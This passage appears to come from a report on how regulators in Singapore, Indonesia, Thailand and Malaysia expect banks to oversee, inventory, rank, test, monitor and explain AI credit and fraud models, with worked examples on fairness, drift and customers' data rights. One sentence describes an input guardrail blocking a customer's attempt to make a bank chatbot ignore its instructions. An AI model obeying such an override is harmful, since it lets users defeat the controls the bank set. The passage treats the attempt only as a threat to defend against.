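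None of the four regulators sets one degree of human oversight for all uses. In the draft Guidelines, MAS proposed "appropriate" human oversight across the life of each AI system and wanted firms to consider reliance when they rank a system's risk. According to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, reliance covers both how much autonomy a firm gives the AI and how far people oversee the process it supports. A bank could therefore take the person out of a decision, but the system would tend to rank as riskier and the other controls on it would have to be stricter.

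In their guidance, OJK and the BOT both call for more human involvement as the risk of an AI use rises. A loan refusal would normally count as high risk, since it can seriously harm the applicant, and an internal search tool as low risk. BNM's discussion paper doesn't prescribe a degree of human involvement, so Malaysian banks have to work one out from BNM's general rules.

| Regulator | Degree of human oversight | When it applies |
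| --- | --- | --- |
| MAS | No fixed degree, set by the system's risk | By October 2028, as a control over the AI life cycle |
| OJK | No fixed degree, rising with risk | Since April 2025, as guidance |
| BOT | No fixed degree, rising with risk | Since September 2025, as guidance |
| BNM | None prescribed | General rules on risk and fair treatment already apply |

Article 10 of Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 gives people a right to object to decisions based only on automated processing, if the decisions have legal consequences or affect them significantly. The financial regulators' texts do not include this right, and neither does Singapore's data protection law. The right gives Indonesian banks a legal reason to involve a person in loan decisions, though they are also tempted to minimize that person's role.

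### A refusal approved in eight seconds

Suppose Aisyah, the stall owner from the earlier example, applies for her loan and the model returns a probability of default of 14%, above the bank's limit of 8%. Her true probability is about 3%. The model learned from salaried workers' data, so it treats her uneven monthly deposits as a sign of trouble. The bank's policy requires a person to make the final decision. A clerk opens the file, sees a red flag next to the score, and clicks "refuse" after eight seconds.

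This bank formally has the strictest degree of oversight, but in practice the model made the decision. Who is responsible for that depends on what the bank asked of the clerk. If 1,000 applications arrive each day, spending eight seconds on each takes a little over two hours. Spending fifteen minutes on each would take 250 hours, or about 36 people working seven hours a day. The clerk doesn't control staffing. Somebody in senior management decided, or let it happen by default, that one person would clear the queue.

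| | Who answers to Aisyah | Who answers to the board | Who answers to the regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | The bank | The senior manager for lending, who owns the model | The bank, and the senior manager it identified under the 2020 guidelines |
| Indonesia | The bank | The director in charge of credit, with the commissioners supervising | The bank and its directors, whom OJK can reassess individually |
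| Malaysia | The bank | The senior officer responsible for lending | The bank and its board, with the officer on its responsibility map |

The clerk doesn't appear in the table. The bank may discipline or retrain the clerk, but that is a matter between employer and employee.

In Singapore, Aisyah could ask for a review under the FEAT principles and submit more evidence of her income. The reviewer would see the uneven deposits and might ask whether the model had made the same mistake with other self-employed applicants. The head of lending would then have to tell the board how many applicants were affected. MAS would probably learn about it from the bank or during an examination, and could ask for the name of the senior manager responsible.

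She has a stronger case against the bank in Indonesia. OJK's consumer protection regulation, POJK 22/2023, makes a financial firm responsible for customers' losses caused by the mistakes or negligence of its managers, its staff or third parties working for it. She would still have to show a loss, which is hard to quantify when she never received the loan. She could also try to object under Article 10. The bank would reply that a clerk made the decision, and the outcome would depend on whether the clerk's eight seconds were enough to make it more than automatic, which the article's wording doesn't settle.

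In Malaysia she would rely on BNM's policy on the fair treatment of financial consumers, which binds the bank, and could complain to the bank and then to BNM. In both Malaysia and Singapore, the independent services that settle disputes between customers and banks generally don't reopen a decision to refuse credit, so she is left with the bank's own complaints process and whatever pressure the regulator applies. The bank might review her file again, but she is unlikely to get compensation in either country.

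### Whether naming a person only moves the blame

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, gave the objection its best-known form in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can protect the system in the same way, by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. The clerk with eight seconds per file also fits her description well.

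Experiments support the worry that people don't catch the machine's mistakes. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students with the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. Some students also followed the aid's wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

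A later experiment came closer to lending than the simulator study with students. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict the outcomes of loans and pretrial releases with help from a risk score. Under most conditions, the participants couldn't judge how accurate the score was, and they didn't rely on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. They weren't professionals, and experienced loan officers might do better, but Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the research on automation in 2010, found over-reliance among experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

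People can also trust a model too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had seen a forecasting model err often preferred a human forecaster, even when the model had done better overall. A loan officer who overrules a good model on instinct can harm applicants too. A bank that simply tells its staff to disagree with models more often may make worse decisions.

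The most important part of the regulators' reply is that they don't hold the clerk responsible. BNM's governor, Ghaffour, said in July 2026 that responsibility stays with the people who govern and lead the bank. Senior managers decide how many reviewers there are, how long each file gets and whether the model is good enough to use. Holding them responsible puts the blame on people who could have prevented a bad result, which removes much of Elish's objection.

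MAS also identified over-reliance on automated output without meaningful human oversight as a risk when it published the draft, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*. Hogan Lovells reports that, under the draft, staff who monitor AI should have the necessary capabilities and authority, and firms should design systems so that people can oversee them. For Aisyah's bank, that could mean showing the deposits on screen before the score and letting a clerk send a file back without missing a target.

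Accountability can make bank staff check AI decisions better, but the effect depends on what they are accountable for. In a follow-up experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from trusting automation too much than the others did. A bank that measures its clerks by files per hour holds them accountable for speed, so it may not get this benefit.

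The reply is weaker when a bank wants to look careful without spending much. Under the draft's ranking method, more human oversight reduces reliance on a model, which tends to lower its rank. A clerk who approves 1,000 files without reviewing them could therefore make a risky model look safer and get it lighter testing, unless the bank or MAS checks what the clerk actually does. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a broader version of this point. It reviews 41 policies and argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed systems, and that an agency should have to show that its proposed oversight works before relying on it.

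A bank could run that test fairly cheaply by slipping 50 refusals it knows are wrong into the queue each month and counting how many the clerks catch. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If the clerks catch only five, the human in the loop isn't an effective check, and the head of lending can report the catch rate to the board. The rate may well be lowest for the powerful, hard-to-explain models a bank depends on most. A person can't review each step taken by AI agents that act in fractions of a second.

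## How banks must find, rank and test the AI they use

Regulators expect a bank to find and list its AI systems, because a head of lending can answer only for the models the bank knows it has. They also expect the bank to rank each system by the harm it could do, test it, and monitor it until the bank retires it. Bankers call this work model risk management, and large banks were doing it for credit models long before any regulator in the region wrote about AI.

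MAS has written the most complete version for AI. It expects banks to find, list and rank their AI from October 2027, and to have life cycle controls, such as data checks, testing and monitoring, in place by October 2028.

OJK and the BOT cover the life cycle in less detail, and BNM has not yet written any steps specific to AI.

### Finding the AI

A bank can easily find its credit model because a team spent months building it. AI is harder to find when a software supplier adds an assistant to the email program staff already use, or when a marketing employee pastes customer complaints into a public chatbot. Neither goes through the bank's approval process, and both can leak data.

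MAS proposed that firms set definitions, criteria and processes so that every department identifies AI in the same way. A control function, meaning a department such as risk management that doesn't run the business in question, would be responsible for this. It would also have the final say on how to classify a system, according to *Singapore’s New AI Risk Guidelines and Institutional Resilience* by Kovrr, a company that sells risk-measurement software. Otherwise, a head of lending could avoid testing a scoring model by classifying it as a spreadsheet.

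ASIFMA asked MAS whether firms should find the AI they use with automated discovery tools, signed statements from staff (attestations), or both. Using both would work best. The bank's network logs may show visits to a chatbot that staff use against the rules and won't declare. Managers can report an AI feature they use every day in software the bank installed years ago, which the logs probably won't reveal.

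The industry also objected to what MAS counted as AI. Baker McKenzie explains that AI in the draft could mean a model, a system or a use case. ASIFMA wanted MAS to stop using these words interchangeably, because the risk depends on how a firm uses the AI. Suppose a bank runs one language model in one summarising tool, which staff use to shorten internal circulars and loan officers use to summarise applicants' bank statements. The bank has one model, one system and two use cases. The second use is riskier, because a mistake in summarising a bank statement can lead the bank to wrongly refuse a loan, while a mistake in a circular wastes staff time.

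Listing AI by model rather than by use case can also make the list longer. DBS said in 2025 that it had more than 1,500 AI models in over 370 use cases, so its list by model would be about four times as long.

ASIFMA asked MAS to adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This would help a bank that works in several countries use one definition everywhere. It wouldn't shorten a bank's list of AI systems much, since credit scores, fraud models and chatbots all fit the definition. ASIFMA's point about use matters more because it affects how a bank ranks the AI it finds.

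ASIFMA also found it unclear which minor uses the draft covered. The draft's annex left out uses such as summarising research papers, but included IT helpdesk bots and tools that review contracts. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) compares the draft's baseline duties with the fuller ones for firms that have built AI into their business. ASIFMA noticed a footnote suggesting that life cycle controls might apply even to firms that needed only basic AI policies.

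ASIFMA wanted MAS to concentrate on AI that affects clients or regulated business, and gave anomaly detection as an example of a low-impact internal tool. Whether a tool is internal is a poor test of its impact by itself. Anomaly detection can do little harm when it monitors server temperatures, but when a bank runs it on customers' accounts, the results determine whom the bank investigates for money laundering.

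### The inventory

MAS proposed that each firm keep an "accurate and up-to-date" AI inventory. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* describes it as a comprehensive list of the firm's AI use cases. An entry for the model that scores Aisyah might look like the one below. The fields are illustrative, not MAS's template.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Use | Estimates the probability of default for personal and small business loans |
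| Owner | Head of personal lending |
| Built by | The bank's data science team |
| Data it learned from | Borrowers from 2019 to 2024, mostly salaried |
| Takes input from | Generative tool that reads bank statements |
| Feeds | Loan officer's screen, interest rate calculation |
| Rank | High |
| Last validated | March 2026 |
| If it fails | Loan officers assess applications by hand |

In an emergency, a bank will need the lines showing what the model takes in and where its output goes. If someone discovers that the statement reader sometimes adds a zero to monthly takings, the bank can see at once which decisions used the wrong figures, which it couldn't do from a list of names alone.

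ASIFMA warned that a register with every attribute for every use, model, system and supplier feature would be an "immense operational burden" and would discourage firms from using AI. It proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and minimal entries for the rest. Suppose a bank has 400 uses and a full entry has 20 fields. If every use needed a full entry, the bank would have to keep 8,000 fields current. If 60 uses needed full entries and the other 340 needed five fields each, the total would be 2,900.

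Keeping a short entry is a sensible way to save work if it contains enough detail for the bank to notice a change in risk. For example, the lending department could start using a tool that summarises circulars without any change to its software. If the entry records only the tool's name and supplier, the bank could miss that it now belongs in the higher-risk group.

ASIFMA also asked whether ten AI agents running on one system needed ten entries, whether a foreign bank could keep its inventory at its global head office, and which AI counted as relevant to Singapore when a platform served clients in many countries. A head-office inventory seems harmless if the Singapore branch can produce its own part when MAS asks.

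The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents fund managers, objected more broadly that existing rules already cover AI, since fund managers have to give accurate information and keep their systems secure whatever technology they use. It feared that detailed guidance would have a "chilling effect" on innovation, and asked MAS to wait for IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, to finish its own work. If MAS went ahead anyway, the Institute wanted firms to be free to choose how they rank AI risks.

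Malaysia is a rough comparison. Its banks have so far relied on existing rules, and only a third of those in the July 2026 survey reported structured AI governance. Malaysian banks differ from global fund managers, but the result suggests that general rules alone don't lead most firms to organise this work.

MAS didn't take up the broad objection. Its clearest concession was the extra year for life cycle controls. Tan also reports that firms should decide how best to meet the expectations given the nature and scale of their AI use, which leaves room for shorter entries on minor tools. MAS plans to consult on agents in 2027, which partly addresses ASIFMA's complaint that MAS was still relying on the assumptions of older machine learning. Neither Tan nor Xinhua reports a new definition of AI or an exemption for low-risk internal uses.

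### Ranking by impact, complexity and reliance

In a materiality assessment, a bank ranks each AI use by how much harm its failure could do. The draft Guidelines used three criteria:

- Impact is the potential consequence if the AI fails or someone misuses it, for the firm, its customers and others.
- Complexity comes from the technology, for example how many interacting parts a model has and how new it is to the bank.
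- Reliance is how much autonomy the bank gives the AI and how closely people oversee it.

These criteria come from the draft. Press accounts of the final text report that controls should be proportionate to risk but do not name the criteria, so a bank would be wise to check the final wording before building a scoring system on the draft criteria.

A bank could score each criterion from 1 to 3. The scores below, again illustrative, show how three common systems might rate.

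| System | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan-approval model | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Fraud-blocking model | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Internal document summariser | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The loan model scores 3 for impact because a wrong refusal hurts the applicant and a wrong approval can hurt both the applicant and the bank. It may contain thousands of interacting terms, but it produces a single number that the bank can later compare with what happened. A loan officer makes the decision, so reliance is 2. If the officer has only eight seconds per file, reliance should be 3.

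The fraud model ranks at the top for reliance because it blocks payments before anyone looks at them. Its impact is also high, since wrongly blocked payments can leave a stall owner unable to pay her supplier, and missed fraud can let thieves empty customers' accounts.

The summariser uses a large language model, by far the most complicated technology of the three. But staff can open the original circular, and a bad summary rarely reaches a customer.

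ASIFMA's strongest criticism of the draft was that MAS should not use complexity as a primary driver of the ranking. The table helps to explain why. If the bank replaced its loan model with a short formula, the model's complexity score would fall to 1 and its total to 6, only one point above the summariser's. If the bank ranked each system by its highest score instead of its total, all three would tie at 3, and a summariser for circulars would get the same tests as a model that decides who can borrow.

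Complexity still matters because a complicated model's failures are harder to predict and notice. But it has more to do with the kind of testing a system needs than with how much the outcome matters. A bank could rank systems by impact and reliance, then use complexity to choose the tests. The freedom of method that the Investment Company Institute requested would allow this.

Banks rank each system's risk twice, before and after controls. The fraud model starts as high risk, and a team that releases wrongly blocked payments within ten minutes reduces the remaining risk. The second ranking is reliable only if the controls work. Kovrr quotes the draft as expecting the remaining risk, or "residual risk materiality", to be within the firm's risk appetite before the firm puts a system into use.

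OJK and the BOT also want banks to apply stronger controls to riskier AI, and let each bank choose the method. In Indonesia, Article 34 of the Personal Data Protection Law legally requires banks to assess the impact of high-risk processing of personal data, including automated decisions with legal consequences and systematic scoring of people. Credit models probably fall under this rule. The assessment covers harm to the people whose data the bank uses, but doesn't measure how much money the bank could lose if a model is wrong.

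### Data and fairness

After ranking a system, the bank checks the data behind it. Aisyah's bank built its score from data on salaried borrowers, and careful programming cannot make up for the missing data on stall owners. The bank should compare the people in its data with the people who apply, find out where each field came from, and look for gaps. A field that is blank for a fifth of self-employed applicants may act as a penalty for being self-employed.

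The FEAT principles don't say how to measure a systematic disadvantage, so the Veritas consortium developed a fairness method, published in January 2021 with credit scoring and customer marketing as its first two uses. Under this method, a bank describes the system's aims and context, examines its data and models for unintended bias, measures the disadvantage to particular groups, justifies its use of personal attributes, and reviews how it monitors the system. Veritas later released open-source software to calculate the measures. In 2023 it extended the software to the other FEAT principles, after seven financial institutions had tried the method in their own governance.

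Suppose 1,000 salaried and 1,000 self-employed people apply for loans, and 900 people in each group would repay. The model approves 810 of the salaried people who would repay, or 90%, and 630 of the self-employed people who would repay, or 70%. Dividing one rate by the other gives:

70% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.78

A common rule of thumb, taken from 1978 US hiring guidance, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. This model's ratio would fall just below that threshold. The bank would then look for the cause, such as how the model treats uneven deposits, and either fix or justify it.

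In practice the bank can't do this calculation directly. It never lent to the 270 self-employed people it wrongly refused, so it doesn't know that they would have repaid. It can check whether they repaid loans from other lenders, if the credit bureau has records, or it can approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see who repays. Some lenders approve such a sample and accept the extra defaults to get this information.

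Choosing a measure is also difficult. A bank might want equal approval rates for both groups, equal approval rates among people who would repay, or a 3% score to mean the same risk in both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that these aims can conflict. If two groups default at different rates, and a yes-or-no prediction of default is equally but imperfectly reliable for both, at least one of its error rates must differ between the groups.

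The Veritas software suggests a measure based on the user's answers to questions such as whether the decision benefits or harms people. The bank itself still has to judge whether a gap of 20 points is acceptable.

None of the four regulators has set a numerical pass mark for fairness. OJK and the BOT include fairness in their guidance, while Malaysia's binding policy on fair treatment of customers covers lending with or without AI. A bank also can't measure a gap between groups if it doesn't record the characteristic that separates them. It may know an applicant's age and sex from an identity card but not whether she is disabled.

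### Validation before launch

Validators, who had no part in building the model, first test it on borrowers who were not in its training data, since any model can look good on the data it was trained on. The best sample usually comes from a later period. If the bank built its score on loans from 2019 to 2024, the validators test it on loans from 2025.

Validators first test whether the model ranks borrowers correctly by risk. They measure how often it gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A result of 50% is no better than chance, and 80% is useful. At 99%, the validators should suspect a mistake, such as a data field that recorded the default itself.

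They also check calibration by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. The totals can match even when the predictions are wrong for parts of the portfolio, as this invented example shows.

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salaried | 9,500 | 285 | 292 |
| Self-employed | 500 | 30 | 15 |
| All | 10,000 | 315 | 307 |

The total is off by less than 3%. But the model predicted twice as many defaults among the self-employed as happened, so the bank charged them too much interest and probably refused others like Aisyah. The validators would find this only if they split the results by type of borrower. Fifteen defaults is too few to be sure of the size of the error, so they would want another year's loans.

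The rest of validation is less mathematical. Validators read the model's documentation and try to rebuild the model from it. They also test the model with strange inputs, such as an income of zero, and compare it with a simpler one. If the simpler model predicts almost as well, the bank may prefer it because staff can explain it more easily. Validators should also be able to stop a launch, but they will rarely do so if their bonuses depend on the lending department's growth.

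Malaysian practice is strongest for credit models of this kind. Banks need BNM's approval to calculate their required capital with their own models, and BNM's capital rules require them to validate those models regularly. The capital rules don't impose these requirements on chatbots or marketing models, so a Malaysian bank can have excellent validators who have never examined much of its AI.

The BOT treats testing as part of developing and securing a system, alongside data quality and protection from attacks. This is useful for fraud models because criminals adapt to them, for example by sending small payments to learn what gets through, whereas borrowers rarely study a credit score to defeat it. Validators can imitate these criminals by changing fraudulent payments slightly and counting how many the model misses.

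OJK's guide has a chapter on audit, and POJK 11/2022 already requires banks to audit their technology internally. Validators check whether a model works, while auditors check whether the bank followed its own process, including whether the validators did their job. An auditor can take 20 systems from the inventory and ask to see their validation reports. It is just as important to choose 20 tools that staff use and check whether they appear in the inventory, because the first test can't find AI that nobody listed.

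### Monitoring, change and retirement

After a model passes its tests, a careful bank introduces it in stages. It can run the model in the background for a month and compare its answers with those of the existing process, then use it for a tenth of applications. The bank also needs a fallback. Loan officers can do the loan model's work by hand, though this is slow. A fraud model needs a faster substitute, perhaps a set of simple rules, because payments can't be delayed for long.

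Monitoring then looks for drift, a change over time in the customers or in how they behave. Lenders often use the population stability index, which compares the shares of applicants in each score band now with the shares when the bank built the model:

PSI = sum of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bank expected 25% of applicants in the weak band, 50% in the middle and 25% in the strong band. This quarter it got 40%, 45% and 15%.

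| Score band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.0705 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.0053 |
| Strong | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.0511 |
| Sum | | | | | 0.127 |

Every product is positive, so shifts in opposite directions can't cancel out. Naeem Siddiqi's textbook *Credit Risk Scorecards* (2006) gives the usual reading: below 0.1 means no significant change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change that needs investigating, and above 0.25 means a major shift. A bank would therefore look for the cause of a result of 0.127. This example illustrates common industry practice, not a regulatory requirement. MAS lets firms choose their own measures and limits.

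The index can show that the applicants have changed, but not whether the model is wrong. Perhaps the bank advertised to market traders and attracted more people with thin credit histories. If 8% of the weak band, 3% of the middle band and 1% of the strong band default, as the model predicts, the average default rate rises from 3.75% to 4.7%, but the model is still accurate. Conversely, if food prices jump and stall owners start defaulting twice as often, their scores may not change, and the index would stay near zero even though the model is failing.

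So the bank also needs data on actual defaults, which takes months to arrive. In the meantime, it can watch for early signs such as missed first payments. Feedback on fraud models comes faster, because customers complain about blocked payments within hours and report stolen money within days or weeks.

The index is also less reliable for small lenders. With three bands and a reliable baseline, random variation alone produces an average index of about 2 divided by the number of applicants. That is a negligible 0.001 for 2,000 applicants, but about 0.1 for 20 applicants, enough to reach Siddiqi's warning level even when nothing has changed. A small lender should collect several months of applications before calculating the index.

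The changes a bank makes when monitoring finds a problem can do as much damage as a bad launch. Retraining the score on newer borrowers creates a new model that needs validation. Lowering the limit from 8% to 6% leaves the model unchanged, but the bank then refuses many more people. A new bank statement layout can also cause errors in the tool that reads it. Banks usually sort changes into minor and major, and send only the major ones back to the validators. Ideally, the team making a change doesn't decide which kind it is.

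When a bank retires an AI system, it has to find everything that still depends on it, and it can use the inventory's "feeds" line for this too. It should also keep the old version and its records. If Aisyah complains in 2028 about a decision from 2026, the bank will need to show which model scored her.

### When there is no single right answer

Generative AI complicates most of these steps. A summary has no single right answer to test against, and a language model can write a different summary each time it gets the same document.

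Turning off the deliberate randomness doesn't fully solve this. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked a language model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero and got 80 different answers. They traced the variation to the way a server groups requests from different users, and got 1,000 identical answers after changing the software. A bank that runs its own model could do the same to make its tests repeatable, although a repeatable answer can still be wrong.

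The bank can often split the output into parts it can check. When the tool reads Aisyah's bank statements, her monthly takings have one right answer, so ordinary software can add up the deposits and compare the total with the tool's figure. That check would have caught RM60,000 in place of RM6,000. The half-page description of her finances is harder to check. Validators can have the tool summarise 300 real files and ask loan officers to count the false statements, invented facts and important omissions in each summary.

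If they find no serious errors in 300 summaries, the true error rate is probably still not zero. Its upper limit, with 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the sample size, which is 1% here. A bank that produces 10,000 summaries a month could therefore still have up to about 100 with serious errors. Whether that is good enough depends on who reads the summaries and what they do next, so the bank has to take the result back to its materiality assessment.

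Marking 300 summaries by hand takes days, so banks are tempted to have another language model do it. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested this approach in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023). Their best judge agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But the judges tended to favour longer answers, and the order of the answers could affect their verdicts. Models have improved a lot since then, so these weaknesses are probably smaller now. A bank should still have people mark a sample and compare their marks with the model's.

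Singapore's banks have two industry texts to help them, one of which is the toolkit from Project MindForge. MAS launched the project in mid-2023, according to Mondo Visione. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management Published for Singapore* explains that participating institutions supported the toolkit's handbook with case studies of their own AI. The case studies are in a separate supplement, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners.

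Case studies suit this subject because an instruction like "test your chatbot" is hard to follow without an example. These come from a consortium that Rahmat Lim & Partners describes as one of leading financial institutions, and a firm that volunteers its work for publication is unlikely to choose a failure. A payment company with 30 staff may learn more from them about what to aim for than about what it can afford. The toolkit also came out almost seven months before the final Guidelines, so firms using it need to check it against the final text.

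The other text is the *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* from the Association of Banks in Singapore, the industry's trade body. The association's Standing Committee on Data Management published it on 24 March 2026, four days after MAS released the toolkit. A guardrail is a control around a model that limits what goes in or comes out. An input guardrail might remove identity card numbers from a question before the model receives it, or block a customer's attempt to make the chatbot ignore its instructions. An output guardrail might block an answer that quotes an interest rate the bank doesn't offer.

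Guardrails are useful for generative AI because a bank can't test every question customers might ask, and they catch some of what testing missed. They also make mistakes. A strict filter can turn away a customer who mentions fraud because she wants to report it. Many guardrails are AI models that classify text, so the bank should list, rank and validate them like its other models. It should also measure what a guardrail catches before counting it as a control, just as it should check the work of a clerk who approves files in eight seconds.

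Monitoring also changes. The bank can calculate a stability index for the topics customers ask about, but it will learn more by reading a random sample of conversations each week and tracking how often staff rewrite a draft before sending it. If the rewrite rate falls, the drafts may have improved or staff may have stopped reading them. The bank can find out which by planting a few bad drafts.

The 300 test files stay useful after launch. A new version of the underlying model, or a small change to the written instructions, can improve the average summary while making the tool worse at reading handwritten receipts. If the bank reruns the files after each change, it can compare the results before customers are affected. It also needs to add new files from time to time, including any that caused real mistakes, because a tool tuned against the same 300 files for two years will handle those files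 better than new ones.

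## Explaining AI decisions to customers, staff and supervisors

A bank can validate that its credit model ranks borrowers well and still not know why the model rejected a particular applicant. A rejected applicant wants to know what counted against him and whether he can change it. A loan officer wants to know whether to trust the model's score. A supervisor wants evidence that the bank understands how the model behaves across all its borrowers.

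The same explanation rarely suits customers, staff and supervisors. A bank can show a supervisor everything, but it sometimes has to withhold information from the customer. If a model flags an account for possible money laundering and the bank reports it to the authorities, telling the customer about the report is a crime in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia.

### What regulators ask for

MAS's strongest provision for customers is in its 2018 FEAT principles, under which a firm should explain a decision to any customer who asks. The same document warns that too much transparency could confuse people or help them exploit a model, for example by showing fraudsters which payments get through. The principles leave the level of detail open, so a firm could answer "We considered your income and credit history", which is true of almost every loan and doesn't explain the decision on that applicant's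 loan.

Under MAS's draft AI Guidelines, the amount of explanation needed would depend on risk. According to Baker McKenzie, a firm would decide how much explanation each use of AI needs from its materiality ranking, considering how far the firm relies on AI for the final decision and how much the result affects customers or risk management. Stephenson Harwood also reads the draft as setting higher standards where the effects are significant. Because effects on risk management count, the draft also covers models that customers never deal with, such as one that forecasts how much cash the bank will need next week.

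An opaque model would also rank higher, because opacity counts towards the complexity part of the ranking, according to Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). A bank that used such a model to refuse loans would therefore have to explain its decisions more fully, even though they are harder to explain. The bank could spend more on explaining the model, or give it a smaller role, such as providing a second opinion after a loan officer has read the file.

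MAS placed explanation among the life cycle controls in the draft, so October 2028, the later of the two dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, probably applies to it. Xinhua doesn't name explanation in its list of MAS's key expectations.

OJK and the BOT include transparency and explainability in their guidance but let each bank choose its method. BNM wants the industry's views on the risks of AI, including the difficulty of explaining it.

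| Text | Customer | Employee | Supervisor | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEAT transparency principles | Data used, its effect and the consequences, on request | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Voluntary |
| MAS Guidelines (draft wording) | More explanation where the impact is greater | More where the firm relies on AI for the final decision | More where AI affects risk management | Supervisory expectation, probably from October 2028 |
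| OJK guide | Openness about AI and its results | Explainable results, method left to the bank | Explainable results, method left to the bank | Guidance |
| BOT guidelines | Openness about AI and its results | Explainable results, method left to the bank | Explainable results, method left to the bank | Voluntary |
| BNM discussion paper | Asks for views | Asks for views | Asks for views | None |

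The employee's column has the least in it, and regulators have some reason to be cautious about adding more, because explanations can worsen staff's judgment. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked understood it better but were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

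Neither experiment used loan officers, but a bank still shouldn't assume that a chart beside the score will make its staff more careful. A short warning may work better, such as a note that the bank has tested the model on very few self-employed borrowers.

A supervisor needs a third kind of explanation, one that covers the whole model. Specialists call this a global explanation, and they call an account of one decision a local explanation. An examiner who reads 500 refusal letters will learn little about the model. She would learn more by asking which inputs matter most overall, how the score changes as debt rises, and which borrowers the model gets wrong.

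### Rights under data protection law

Data protection law can offer customers more than regulators' guidance does, and Indonesia's gives them the clearest right in the region. Article 10 of its Personal Data Protection Law gives people the right to object to automated decisions, including profiling, which means using data to evaluate a person. For example, a customer could use this right if his bank's automated system refused him a loan.

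Article 10 gives Budi a right to object, but it doesn't oblige the bank to explain the decision or have a person retake it, and it leaves the procedure to a government regulation. Other rights may help him more. He can ask for a copy of his data, have mistakes corrected, and sue for compensation if the bank handled his data unlawfully. The exception to Article 10 for financial supervision by the state covers OJK's work but not an ordinary bank's lending.

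Budi's bank will probably answer that a clerk made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice addressed this defence under a similar article in the EU's data protection regulation. It ruled, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, the bank's defence would fail if a clerk clicked "refuse" after eight seconds. Indonesian courts don't have to follow the ruling, but they will face the same question.

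The same court went further in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could tell her how different data would have changed the result. No data protection law in Southeast Asia gives customers quite as strong a right to an explanation.

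Philippine law comes closest to giving customers a right to an explanation of AI decisions. The Data Privacy Act of 2012 entitles people to information about automated processes that are the sole basis for a decision significantly affecting them. The rules under the Act also bar fully automated decisions with legal effects unless the person consents. A bank can put the consent in its application form, and an applicant who needs the money will sign, so the rule may prevent few such decisions.

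Vietnam also relies on consent. Its data protection law, in force since January 2026, bars lenders from using a person's credit information to score them without their consent.

Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand give customers no specific right over automated decisions. All three let people see and correct their personal data, which would help an applicant whose bank had recorded monthly takings of 600 instead of 6,000. Thailand has a general right to object to some uses of data, but it doesn't normally cover data that a bank needs for a contract the customer requested. Malaysia's data protection commissioner consulted in 2025 on guidelines for automated decisions and profiling, which would fill part of the gap.

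| Country | Right over automated decisions in data protection law |
| --- | --- |
| Indonesia | Right to object |
| Philippines | Right to information, and consent needed for some decisions |
| Vietnam | Consent needed for credit scoring |
| Singapore | None, but access and correction |
| Malaysia | None, but access and correction |
| Thailand | None specific, but access, correction and a limited right to object |

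Credit reporting rules sometimes help applicants where data protection law doesn't. In Thailand, a lender that refuses someone because of credit bureau data must give the reason in writing and name the source, and the applicant can then check the data free of charge. In Singapore, an applicant can get a free report from the credit bureau within 30 days of the bank's decision. These rules cover the data behind the score, not how the model weighed it, but errors in the data are often the easiest problem for an applicant to prove.

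### Dividing a score among its inputs

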